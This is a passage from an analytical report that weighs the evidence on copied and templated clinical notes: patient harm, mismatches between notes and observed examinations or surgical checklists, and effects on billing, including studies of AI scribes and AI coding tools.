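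In the paralyzed man's case, the doctors may have examined him and failed to update the text, or they may never have examined his legs. MacDonald also raises the possibility that the nurse told a team that was not responsible for the patient, or did not pass on the finding at all. The nurses' notes contained accurate information all along, but MacDonald cites research in which attending physicians and residents viewed fewer than 20% of nurses' notes. Copying may have caused harm in this case by giving everyone who opened the doctors' notes a reason not to look further.

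Cases like these show that copied text can contribute to serious harm, but not how often it does. A case is published only if someone notices the injury, traces it to the notes, recognizes that the text was copied and thinks the case is worth reporting. No one has counted the injuries that went unreported, or the copied notes that did no harm. The benefits of copying are even harder to see, because there is no case report about a patient like Mrs. Hale who avoided penicillin because her resident copied a line forward.

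Voluntary reporting systems have the same weakness. Tsou and colleagues also looked at 12 copying incidents that health care providers reported to a patient safety organization between 2013 and 2015. None was serious, though several could have been. In one, a nurse copied one order into the next, so two biopsy samples were both marked "left" although one came from the right side. In another, a consultant copied inaccurate text from the main team's notes, and the error changed the patient's diagnosis and treatment. Twelve reports in three years could mean such incidents are rare, or that people seldom report them.

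### The study behind the 2.6% figure

Tsou and colleagues searched the literature from January 2010 to January 2015 and included 51 publications. They found only two studies that linked copying to patient outcomes, and they called the evidence of direct risk "sparse".

One of the two studies, by Turchin and colleagues, followed patients with diabetes whose doctors had recorded advice about diet, exercise or weight. When doctors wrote about the advice in new words, each additional monthly session was associated with a roughly fourfold increase in the rate at which patients reached their blood sugar target. When doctors copied the statement from the previous note, patients did no better than if the record had contained no advice. A more plausible explanation than the copying itself is that many of these doctors had not given the advice that day, or had hurried through it. Patients who were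 making progress may also have given their doctors more to write about.

The 2.6% comes from the other study, *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013). The researchers used records of 212,165 primary care visits in 2006 and 2007 at a Veterans Affairs facility and a private health system. A computer search picked out visits that led to an unplanned hospital stay or another visit within 14 days. Physicians read samples of these records, along with a control sample of other visits, and looked for cases where the doctor had enough information to make or pursue the right diagnosis but did not. They found 190 such errors.

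In 14 of the 190 cases (7.4%), the doctor had pasted earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. The reviewers judged that copying mistakes contributed to the error in five of those 14 cases (35.7%), or 2.6% of all 190. With so few cases, the 2.6% figure is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 6%.

The figure is uncertain for several other reasons. Only one reviewer judged what had contributed to each error. When a second reviewer looked at a tenth of the records, the two agreed only moderately on which part of the diagnostic process had failed (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The reviewers also knew how each case had turned out, which can make a mistake look more obvious than it was. Singh and colleagues did not interview the doctors, who might have explained what they had relied on.

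The study's main weakness is that it doesn't report how often doctors copied old notes in visits without an error. If they did so in 7% of those visits too, copying would be no more common where diagnosis failed than where it succeeded. If they did so in only 2%, copying would look much more suspicious. The reviewers' judgment that copying contributed to five errors is still evidence, but it does not establish the "causative link" that Tsou and colleagues say the study demonstrated.

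Even if the figures are taken at face value, copying was a small factor. Problems with taking the patient's history contributed to 56.3% of the errors and problems with the physical examination to 47.4%. In 29 cases (15.3%), the doctor had failed to review earlier documentation, nearly six times as many as involved a copying mistake. Copying could have contributed indirectly to those 29 cases if long, repetitive notes discouraged doctors from reading the record, but Singh and colleagues did not test this. The data also come from a time before most American doctors used electronic records.

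Some later publications misreport this result. Tsou and colleagues describe the 2.6% as the share of errors in which patients had to seek further unplanned care, and the Joint Commission copied that description into its bulletin. But 13 of the 190 errors came from the control visits, which by definition had no such follow-up. Dean writes that experts attributed more than 35% of the 190 errors to copying mistakes, which is nearly 14 times the correct figure, apparently because she took a share of the 14 cases for a share of all the errors.

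### What malpractice claims can add

Malpractice insurers see injuries that researchers would not find in a sample of clinic visits. *Electronic health record-related events in medical malpractice claims* (Graber, Siegal and colleagues, 2019) examined claims coded in a large American database in 2012 and 2013. Problems with health information technology contributed to 248 of them, fewer than 1%. More than 80% of the 248 involved moderate or severe harm, but these cases included all kinds of technical and human failures, such as medication errors, as well as copying.

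*Identifying Electronic Health Record Contributions to Diagnostic Error in Ambulatory Settings* (Krevat, Samuel and colleagues, 2023) used the same database for claims that closed between 2015 and 2021. Two physicians read summaries of 238 claims about diagnosis in which coders had marked the record system as a factor, and concluded that it might have contributed to a diagnostic error in 122. Only eight of these involved a documentation error, while ordering errors and errors in interpreting data each appeared in 56. The study did not count copying separately, so other categories could include some errors caused by copying, for example if a doctor misread a test result because of an outdated note.

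Two insurers have counted claims that involve copied text. According to CRICO, the insurer for Harvard's medical institutions, about 1% of the cases in its national database that closed from 2017 to 2021 involved electronic records. About a third of those, or roughly one in 300 of all cases, involved copied or automatically filled text. Ranum reports in *EHRs Continue to Lead to Medical Malpractice Suits* that another insurer, The Doctors Company, closed 216 claims between 2010 and 2018 in which electronic records had contributed to an injury, or 1.1% of all its claims. Copied or automatically filled text was a factor in 29 of them, or about one in 700 of all claims.

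One of Ranum's cases resembles the PSNet case. Nurses and a physical therapist noticed that a patient with a malformed blood vessel in the neck was getting weaker, but the doctor copied and pasted his notes for four days and recorded no change. The patient now has incomplete quadriplegia. In another case, a 38-year-old man saw his doctor for shortness of breath and dizziness and died of a clot in the lung five days later. The note from that visit was identical to one from three months earlier, including the vital signs and spelling mistakes. CRICO's *Malpractice Risks Associated with Electronic Health Records* describes a patient who developed amiodarone poisoning after a doctor copied a history and drug list that did not show the patient was already taking this heart drug.

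Copying is therefore a rare factor in claims, but it could still be a common factor in injuries. According to a commentary published with the study by Singh and colleagues, only about 1% of negligent injuries lead to a claim, and those that do tend to be severe and clearly documented. Claims data could therefore understate or overstate the role of copying, because a lawyer may never notice a temporal error in one line of a long note, while a cloned note with outdated vital signs is excellent evidence for the patient's side.

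The quality of that evidence may also explain how these claims end. In CRICO's *Copy and Paste Risk*, the claims manager Amy Germond says that when copying does come up, the insurer closes more of the cases with a payment than without one. A doctor whose note is a copy of an old one will find it hard to prove that he examined the patient, even if he did, and his insurer may prefer to settle. The payments therefore don't necessarily mean that copying caused more blameworthy injuries. When CRICO does pay in these cases, it pays an average of about $450,000, which is not significantly different from other cases.

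### Sicker patients have more copied text

Another approach is to compare patients whose notes contain a lot of copied text with patients whose notes contain little. Grattan and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that heavy duplication is associated with hospital readmissions and infections caught in hospital. One of them, *An evaluation of copy and paste events in electronic notes*, by Wang, Carrington and colleagues (2023), deals with hospital-acquired conditions, which are complications that begin during a stay, such as infections, falls and pressure sores. If copying made care worse, one would expect an association like this, but it could also appear if copying had no effect on care.

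This is because very ill patients stay longer, which gives doctors more earlier notes to copy from and patients more days on which to catch an infection. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 patients stay for three days and have notes that are 30% copied, while another 100 stay for 15 days and have notes that are 60% copied. Each patient has a 1% chance of catching an infection per day, whatever is in the notes.

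About three of the short-stay patients and 14 of the long-stay patients will catch an infection. Since most of the infected patients had long stays, their notes will be 55% copied on average, compared with 44% for the uninfected patients. A researcher who compared only these averages would find a clear link between copying and infection, even though copying had no effect.

Severity of illness can also link copying to complications, even among patients who stay equally long. A patient with several failing organs needs a longer plan, which takes more effort to rewrite each day and so may be copied more often, and she is also more vulnerable to complications. An infection may then lengthen her stay by a week, which adds another week of copied notes, so some of the copying would result from the complication. Grattan and colleagues could not fully account for severity in their own data because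 the record system does not store it in a form they could extract.

A fairer comparison would match patients by severity and day of stay, and would count only text that doctors copied before the complication began. Researchers would also need to check whether the copied text was wrong, because a correct allergy and an outdated drug dose both count as copied. Even then, the busiest or least careful doctors might copy more and also make more mistakes at the bedside. Changing how much doctors can copy and then following their patients, as in a study of a copying restriction in Taiwan, gives better evidence of whether copying causes harm.

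## Do templated statements describe what clinicians did?

Observers who followed doctors in two American emergency departments could confirm only about half of the physical examinations in the doctors' notes. Video studies of operating rooms have found a similar gap between completed safety checklists and what the staff said and did.

An attestation can be false on the day its author signs it, unlike a copied plan, which was usually true when it was first written. Mrs. Hale's note contained the template's line "No leg swelling" although nobody had looked at her legs. Her legs may well have been fine. In that case, only the implied claim that someone had examined them was false, and nothing else in her record would contradict it. Researchers have to watch or record clinicians to find such errors.

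### Following emergency doctors on their shifts

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared residents' notes with what observers saw and recorded. Between 2016 and 2018, observers accompanied nine emergency medicine residents to 180 patients, ten per resident at each of two teaching hospitals. The residents believed the researchers were studying how they took histories and examined people, and learned only later that the subject was the accuracy of their notes. Two devices in the room recorded the conversation while an observer marked each step of the examination on a form. Most of the observers were undergraduates who had passed a video test. When two observers watched the same examination, their forms agreed 96.8% of the time.

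The researchers compared these observations with the review of systems and the physical examination in the final note. The review of systems lists the symptoms a doctor has asked about, grouped into 14 body systems such as the heart or the skin. American payment rules at the time rewarded long lists. The researchers decided doubtful cases in the doctors' favor. For example, if a symptom could belong to more than one system, they chose the one that gave the highest count for the conversation and the lowest for the note.

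The typical note covered all 14 systems, while the typical conversation covered five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5%.

That figure depends heavily on how one phrase is counted. In 97 of the 177 notes in this part of the study, the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent. Berdahl and colleagues counted this as a claim to have reviewed all 14 systems. Suppose a doctor asks about five systems, lists those five and two more, and adds the phrase. The researchers would count five of 14 documented systems as confirmed, or 36%. If they ignored the phrase, they would count five of seven, or 71%. When they ignored it throughout the study, the confirmed share rose to 54.2% (707 of 1,304).

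The phrase added 657 systems to the documented total but only 48 to the confirmed total, so doctors and patients had discussed about 7% of the systems that the phrase alone covered. Doctors who used it had discussed a median of five systems with the patient, and doctors who listed every system individually had discussed four. The phrase therefore made the notes look much more thorough, although the conversations covered about the same number of systems.

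Some doctors may have meant only that the patient mentioned no other problems, so the literal reading may be unfair to them. But nearly half of the systems that doctors listed individually also lacked support.

For the physical examination, the researchers counted only statements that an observer could check. "Lungs clear to auscultation" qualified, because it means the doctor used a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not. Observers confirmed 760 (53.2%) of the 1,429 body systems that had a checkable statement.

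### Unsupported entries were mostly about something else

The doctors usually examined the part of the body the patient had complained about. Berdahl and colleagues compared three kinds of complaint with three regions of the body. The table shows the share of documented examinations that the observers did not see.

| Patient's complaint | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitals |
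|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, nose or throat | 0% (0 of 8) | 29% (2 of 7) | 60% (3 of 5) |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 85% (22 of 26) | 11% (4 of 38) | 33% (13 of 39) |
| Abdominal, urinary or genital | 82% (27 of 33) | 18% (8 of 45) | 5% (3 of 55) |

Overall, 7% of the examinations that matched the complaint were unsupported, compared with 48% of the others. Some of the groups are very small, and nobody has validated this way of judging relevance, but the difference is large.

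The notes were therefore more reliable for the patient's treatment that day than the overall 53.2% suggests. The risk is greater for people who read the notes later with a different question. A doctor who sees the same patient for an earache a month later may believe that the ears were normal in the emergency department, when probably nobody examined them.

Nine residents from one training program can't represent all doctors, and their notes are now at least eight years old. The observers may also have missed things, such as a second visit to the bedside or a step that only a physician would notice. Supervising doctors could edit the notes, so some entries may describe an examination that a supervisor performed while the observer was following the resident. But the residents knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more thorough than usual. Three more residents withdrew their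 data, citing privacy, after they learned the study's real purpose. If their notes were less accurate than the rest, the published figures are too favorable.

### Hidden recorders and older studies

In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) sent actors with hidden recorders to 36 physicians, so the physicians did not know which visits were being observed. In 105 visits, they documented 181 findings that the recordings contradicted or did not support, about 1.7 per note, and left out 455 that belonged in the notes. Ninety percent of the notes had at least one error. The rate of 1.7 per note can't be compared directly with Berdahl and colleagues' percentages, which refer to whole body systems.

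The Veterans Affairs study *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes with video recordings of 49 visits to 11 clinicians. Nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that the reviewers could not verify. Some of this may still be true, since a clinician may remember something from an earlier visit or have read it in the chart. The same notes scored above 4 out of 5 on every quality measure except thoroughness, so a note can score well and still contain statements that reviewers cannot verify.

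Older research gives more favorable results. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review from 2009, reports the specificity of medical records, meaning how often the record omits an action that the clinician did not perform. In two studies, the median specificity was 90% and 97%. For the reviews of systems in Berdahl and colleagues' study, specificity was at most 30%, calculated from their totals, or at most 66% without the "all other systems negative" phrase.

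The type of statement may explain much of this difference. In one of the older studies, specificity was 99% for advice about smoking and 100% for advice about alcohol. A doctor probably had to write those entries deliberately, whereas a template or stock phrase can fill in a review of systems. The studies also differ in period and setting, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Checklists and double-checks

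Surgical teams around the world use a World Health Organization safety checklist. They are supposed to stop and go through it aloud at three points: before anesthesia (sign-in), before the first cut (time-out) and before the patient leaves the room (sign-out). *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the ticks in the electronic record with video and audio recordings of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital. Nurses had ticked 89% of the items on average, but the teams had spoken only 47% of them aloud at the right time.

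Not all of the missing items were missing checks, as a few examples show.

| Item | Ticked | Spoken at the right time | What the recordings showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 87% | 100% | Staff checked it but did not always tick it |
| Pulse oximeter works | 80% | 2% | Staff checked it without saying so |
| Patient's position | 96% | 0% | If staff mentioned it, they did so before anesthesia |
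| Count of needles, instruments and sponges | 100% | 42% | Staff counted aloud every time, but often too early |
| Team members introduce themselves | 96% | 7% | Hardly any teams did this at the time-out |

A tick for the oximeter was misleading only if the tick meant that the team had discussed the oximeter. An early sponge count is more worrying, because a sponge could go missing between the count and the closing of the wound. Introductions differ from both because they have to be spoken. Some ticks must have been false, because the record contained a sign-out for 42 operations but the team held one in only 36.

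The ticks also fell into two patterns, which look more like habits of filling in a form than descriptions of 45 different operations. In 31 of the 45 records, nurses ticked 12 of the 15 sign-in items every time. In the other 14, they left five items blank every time, including the check of the anesthesia machine.

Other hospitals have had similar results. In a Belgian study of 212 blood vessel procedures, Rennie, Soenens and colleagues' *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (2026), staff reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items, while reviewers of the video saw 46.8%. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out or to complete it thoroughly. (These details come from a summary by the company that sells the video system.) At an Australian hospital, the notes showed 100% compliance with the checklist, but observers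 found only 3.5%, according to Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*

The gap can be avoided. In *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (2019), Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues observed operations at a Swiss hospital. Teams followed the time-out 96% to 100% of the time but the sign-out only 22% of the time, mainly because someone was busy or had already left. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) examined 294 operations at five British hospitals. The share of time-outs in which the team covered all the information ranged from 15% at one hospital to 83% at another. Surgical specialty made no significant difference to how often teams attempted the checklist, so the paper suggests that each hospital's culture explains the variation.

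It can also be unclear what a nurse means by signing that a medication was "checked". Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs. The second nurse should work out the answer independently, because someone who has already heard it is likely to agree. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) includes an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues, in which nurses did the required double-check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Two signatures may therefore accurately show that two nurses were involved but give a false impression of how they checked.

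*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes how nurses met the two-signature rule with "primed" checks, in which the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer. They lacked the staff and time for independent checks, and some thought a second check of a familiar drug was unnecessary. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", a reason a resident might also give for copying a note forward.

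### A compulsory question that doctors thought pointless

*Meaningless Use* (Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues, 2023) examined whether clinicians make up answers to questions that seem pointless to them. At a New York hospital, the software required emergency clinicians to enter a patient's employment status before they could admit the patient, though they had little reason to care about it. The options included "employed", "retired", "unemployed" and "N/A". The researchers compared the entries for 100 patients with what registration clerks had recorded separately.

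Clinicians chose "N/A" for 92 patients and "retired" for the other eight, seven of whom were retired according to the clerks. When the researchers asked 45 clinicians about the question, almost all of those who did not answer it said it had nothing to do with the patient's care.

So the clinicians neglected the question but rarely made up an answer. "N/A" was wrong for patients who had jobs (17 or 35 of the 100, since the paper gives inconsistent totals), but it did not imply that anyone had asked. The form let clinicians easily skip the question without recording something that had not happened. Many examination templates instead start with normal findings, and the doctor has to delete whatever she did not check. Under time pressure, she may leave a false statement in place because deleting it takes longer.

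This comparison suggests that clinicians skip a task when it seems pointless, and that the form's design affects whether they then record it as done. The comparison is indirect because no one gave the same clinicians both kinds of form. An employment question also matters less legally and financially than a physical examination.

### Payment, default text, time or dishonesty?

Four explanations for false attestations are common, and the evidence separates them only partly.

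Payment rules gave American doctors a reason to document more systems than they reviewed. Berdahl and colleagues chose two hospitals partly to see whether local billing pressure mattered, and each resident behaved much the same at both. That is weak evidence against an effect of local pressure, but it can't rule out an effect of national rules, which applied to both. The checklist studies are more informative because they found an equally wide gap, even though ticking a box for team introductions is unlikely to earn money. Payment therefore can't be the only cause. In a July commentary in Medical Economics (2026), a physician complains that colleagues still sign unedited templates even though the extent of the examination is no longer a critical factor in the billing level. His example is a surgeon's note recording a normal breast examination that his wife never had. This is only an anecdote,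 but if such notes remain common, habit or software may have kept them going after the incentive ended.

Default text would explain why unsupported examinations were mostly of irrelevant body parts, where a doctor has least reason to read what the template inserted. It would also explain why so few of the systems covered by the stock phrase had come up in conversation. But Berdahl and colleagues could not tell which statements came from templates and which the doctors had typed. Human scribes, who write the note for the doctor, made little difference. Observers confirmed 53.6% of the examinations in visits with a scribe and 52.8% in visits without one. However, all the visits with a scribe were at one of the two hospitals, and the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

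Time pressure explains skipped work well. Zhao and colleagues list heavy workloads, interruptions and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons for missed double-checks, and the Swiss teams skipped sign-outs because people were busy. Time pressure explains less well why someone then signs for the skipped work, although an honest correction also takes time. Berdahl and colleagues did not measure how busy the residents were. Guilherme and colleagues found no significant difference between busy and quiet hours, but they had only seven accurate entries, all by the same physician, so their test was very unlikely to detect one.

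None of the studies can show intent, because a doctor who lies about an examination, one who forgets to edit the template and one who wrongly remembers doing the examination all leave the same sentence in the record. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), a commentary on the Belgian study, suggests that what clinicians do can differ from what they believe they do. In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014), surgeons, nurses and anesthetists in Ontario said that staff often documented the checklist as complete when it was not, so at least some people know this happens.

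An experiment could separate the effect of default text from the other causes. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to a template with normal findings filled in or the same template with blank fields, and record what both groups do at the bedside. If doctors with the blank template made fewer false statements but did the same number of examinations, the default text would have caused the difference.

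## What did cloned notes do to billing?

Until 2021, American doctors could charge more for an office visit if they recorded a longer history and a fuller examination, and templates and copied text let them do that in seconds. Federal officials warned in 2012 that some providers might be cloning notes to inflate their bills. But publicly known cases are rare, and the official reports contain no estimate of what cloned notes cost. Doctors can no longer charge more for recording longer histories and examinations, yet the average note has kept growing and doctors bill more visits at the higher levels. Insurers now blame AI tools for part of the increase.

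### How a note set the price of a visit

Doctors in the United States bill most office visits at one of five levels, each paying more than the one below. The gap between neighboring levels may be only $10 to $40, according to *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, a study by the health data company Trilliant Health. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, issued guidelines in 1995 and 1997 on what a note had to contain to justify each level. Doctors could follow either version, and many private insurers used them too.

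Both versions scored a note on its history, its physical examination and its medical decision-making, meaning how difficult and risky the problem was. The history included the review of systems and the patient's past, family and social history. The 1995 version scored the examination by counting body areas and organ systems, while the 1997 version counted specific findings from a list. For a patient the practice already knew, the doctor could bill a level if two of the three components reached it. A long history and a long examination could therefore set the price of a visit for a trivial problem.

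Mr. Reed, an invented patient, twisted his ankle playing soccer yesterday. His regular doctor asks when and how it happened, where it hurts, how bad the pain is and whether his foot feels numb. She examines the ankle and the pulses in his foot, finds a mild sprain, and recommends rest and ice. The table shows how her note scores under the 1995 version, first as she would have typed it and then with a template's additions.

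| Component | What the doctor did | Level | What the template adds | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Asked about the injury and one body system | 3 | Stored past, family and social history, and "all other systems negative" | 5 |
| Examination | Examined the ankle and the pulses | 3 | Normal findings for eight organ systems | 5 |
| Decision-making | Diagnosed a simple sprain | 3 | Nothing | 3 |

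The typed note supports level 3. With the template, two components reach level 5, so on paper the whole visit does too. Copying forward the full examination from Mr. Reed's last annual checkup would have had the same effect. Much of the increase in the history component came from the stock phrase, which Berdahl and colleagues found to be a poor guide to what doctors had asked.

An auditor could still object, because Medicare pays only for reasonable and necessary care, and a sprained ankle does not require an examination of the heart and abdomen. But the auditor would have to read the note to notice, and insurers pay most claims without reading the notes.

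### Why an insurer may refuse a cloned note

An insurer pays for a service that a patient needed and received on a particular date. Suppose Mr. Reed comes back twice and his doctor clones the first note each time. Each note would look adequate by itself. But an insurer comparing all three couldn't tell whether the doctor examined the ankle on the second and third visits, or whether it still needed attention, because the cloned text would be the same whether the ankle had healed or was still swollen.

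The insurer can refuse to pay without proving that anything improper happened, because the doctor has to document the service. One new line, such as "swelling down, walking without a limp", would have linked the note to that day's visit.

This reasoning does not require a ban on copying. The American Medical Association's *Are copy/paste functions used in EHR documentation prohibited?* says that no federal regulation forbids copying and pasting in an electronic record. It adds that the treating physician is responsible for the note's accuracy and completeness, however the text was entered.

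### What the government alleged and what it found

In September 2012, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius and Attorney General Eric Holder wrote to the heads of five associations of hospitals and medical schools. They cited signs that some providers were gaming the payment system, possibly by cloning records, and reports that some hospitals were exaggerating how sick their patients were. They insisted that staff verify each patient's information individually instead of pasting it from another record. They also threatened audits, payment cuts and prosecutions.

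The two officials made their allegation without naming a provider or giving figures on cloning. The 75% rise in prosecutions they cited, from 2008 to 2011, covered all types of health care fraud. In its reply, the American Hospital Association agreed that nobody should tolerate the "alleged practices".

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then looked at whether hospitals and Medicare could detect such practices. It surveyed 864 hospitals for *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013), and 95% responded. It was concerned with copying and "overdocumentation", the insertion of false or irrelevant text to make a visit look worth more, as in Mr. Reed's templated note.

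Only 24% of the hospitals had a policy on copying and pasting. Nearly all kept audit logs, which record who changed what and when, but only 44% of the logs recorded whether someone had typed or pasted an entry. Also, 44% of the hospitals said they could delete their logs. The eight hospitals that the investigators visited used the logs to catch staff snooping in the records of celebrities or relatives, but none used them to look for fraud.

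A second study, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014), covered the 18 companies that paid Medicare claims, recovered overpayments or investigated fraud for CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Nine said they could identify copied text in electronic records, and 15 said they could identify overdocumentation. Overdocumentation is easier to spot because it is visible in the record for a single claim, whereas finding a cloned note requires comparing several records. Only three of the 18 companies used audit logs.

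Only two of the contractors reported receiving any guidance from CMS on copied text in the previous two years. CMS had told them in general terms that the original content of a record, any changes, and their dates and authors must be identifiable. The inspector general recommended more guidance and wider use of audit logs. CMS accepted the first recommendation fully and the second in part.

Both reports describe weak safeguards, but neither includes a count of cloned notes or fraudulent bills, and both rely on what hospitals and contractors said about themselves. There was some other evidence that identical notes were becoming more common. *OIG recommends fraud safeguards in hospital EHR technology*, a summary by the law firm Bricker, quotes the inspector general's work plan, which mentions contractors noticing more "identical documentation across services". This is a reported impression,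 and a better record system could have made the same amount of copying easier to see.

Few cases about cloned notes have become public. *EHR Copy and Paste Can Get Physicians Into Trouble*, an article on the medical news site MDedge, describes what it calls a rare case, in which a six-member cardiology group in Somerville, New Jersey, paid $422,000 to settle charges that it had copied and pasted to increase the payments it received. The settlement does not establish that the doctors committed fraud, although MDedge calls the payment a fine.

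Fraud is hard to prove when the main evidence is a cloned note. Under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against cheating the government, prosecutors must show that a provider knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. A careless doctor could equally have written a note with an outdated examination. But a Medicare contractor can demand repayment of an overpayment without showing intent. A former contractor's auditor told MDedge that such cases are frequent but confidential, and that the contractor also educates the doctors involved. If she is right, Medicare has objected to copied notes far more often than public cases suggest.

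### The rules stopped counting, but notes kept growing

Since 2021, the billing level for an office visit has depended only on medical decision-making or on the total time the doctor spends on the visit that day, though doctors must still take whatever history and do whatever examination the patient needs. Similar rules took effect in 2023 for hospital, emergency and nursing home visits, except that time does not count in emergency departments. Mr. Reed's sprain is now billed at level 3, no matter how many normal findings the template adds.

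Bartelt and colleagues found that the average outpatient note kept growing after the reform, and only a minority of clinicians shortened theirs. If payment had been the main reason for long notes, the average should have fallen. The reform may have led that minority to write less while others kept their old templates. Doctors also have other reasons to write long notes, such as fear of lawsuits and the need to keep old facts in view.

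Billing levels went up. Trilliant Health found that the share of established patients' office visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. The new rules probably contributed, because a doctor who handled a complicated problem but wrote a short history could now bill for the complexity. But they can't be the whole explanation, because emergency departments used the old rules until 2023, and their share of visits billed at the second-highest level rose by about as much, from 32.5% to 39.6%.

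The reform also changed which text affects payment. Suppose Mr. Reed's note also records that the doctor reviewed his stable diabetes and high blood pressure and renewed his prescriptions. Managing two chronic illnesses with prescription drugs counts as moderately complex, so the visit moves to level 4. That is correct if she did the work, but not if the lines were copied from his last checkup. An AI scribe could raise the level properly by recording a brief discussion of his diabetes that a busy doctor would have left out, or improperly by recording a passing remark as a problem the doctor managed.

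### Do AI scribes raise doctors' bills?

The best evidence so far comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where physicians could choose whether to use an AI scribe. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. They compared changes in adopters' billing with changes among physicians without a scribe over the same period. This controls for fixed differences between physicians and for trends that affected everyone, such as the new payment rules. The two groups also had similar billing trends before adoption.

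The researchers measured billing in relative value units, the points that Medicare converts into dollars. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07) and 1.81 more per week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. They also had 0.80 more visits per week. Even a physician with 20 visits a week would gain only 0.8 units from the higher billing per visit, less than half the weekly increase. So most of the extra money probably came from seeing more patients.

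Physicians who chose to adopt a scribe may have been planning to see more patients anyway. The study covers only one health system. Holmgren and colleagues also could not tell whether the higher billing per visit reflected more services, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for more than the care or the patient's condition justifies).

Figures from companies that sell scribes are much higher. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes a hospital system that billed 7% more established-patient visits at level 4 and 5% more at level 5 after it introduced a scribe. Revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the UCSF estimate. These numbers come from a report on the financial return from products made by Suki, a scribe company. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) describes another system that reported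 an 11% rise in physicians' work units with a scribe from Abridge. Simple before-and-after figures would include any increase that would have happened without the software, and a vendor has little reason to publicize customers who gained nothing.

Trilliant Health studied six large health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. At each one, the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. The analysis had no comparison group, and most of the adoption came near the end of the period. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a survey in which 21% of clinicians used AI for documentation or coding in 2024 and 28% did in 2026. Scribes are therefore unlikely to explain most of an increase that began in 2018.

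### The dispute over hospital bills

Hospitals have a different incentive. American insurers usually pay them a fixed price for each admission, based on the patient's main diagnosis or operation, and pay more if the record includes certain secondary diagnoses. An AI coding tool can search notes and test results for these diagnoses and suggest adding them to the bill.

Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, looked for signs of this in Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurance claims from April 2022 through March 2025. One test concerned anemia from blood loss after childbirth. The researchers reasoned that if more women were really becoming anemic, more should have needed blood transfusions. They divided hospitals into those where the diagnosis had grown by more than 30% and all others.

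| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia diagnosis, fast-growing hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, fast-growing hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anemia diagnosis, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so some of the rise may have corrected earlier undercoding. But they finished well above the others, which is harder to explain that way unless the others were still missing many cases. Transfusions are also an imperfect test, because doctors often treat milder anemia with iron. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* accuses the researchers of misunderstanding the rules on secondary diagnoses, which let a hospital report a condition that staff monitored or investigated, even if they did not treat it.

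An audit provides more direct evidence of inflation. At one hospital system, the share of maternity admissions with this anemia diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. One of the Blue Cross plans reviewed cases there with an obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. But the plan would benefit from lower bills and had picked an extreme outlier, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals.

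Wennberg and colleagues link the trend to AI only by its timing. They did not compare hospitals that used AI coding tools with hospitals that did not, and human coders had already been adding more secondary diagnoses before these tools arrived. They estimate that more intensive coding caused about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member, so this figure covers all such coding, whether by people or software.

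The same caution applies to the insurers' larger totals. In March 2026, Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* put the national cost at $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The association said this spending "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding, but HFMA (2026), a publication for health care finance staff, reported that AI-enabled coding "drove" the increase. In September, the association estimated that AI-assisted coding had helped add $942 million to its plans' costs from 2023 through 2025. About 70% of this involved secondary diagnoses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

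### Fuller capture or inflation?

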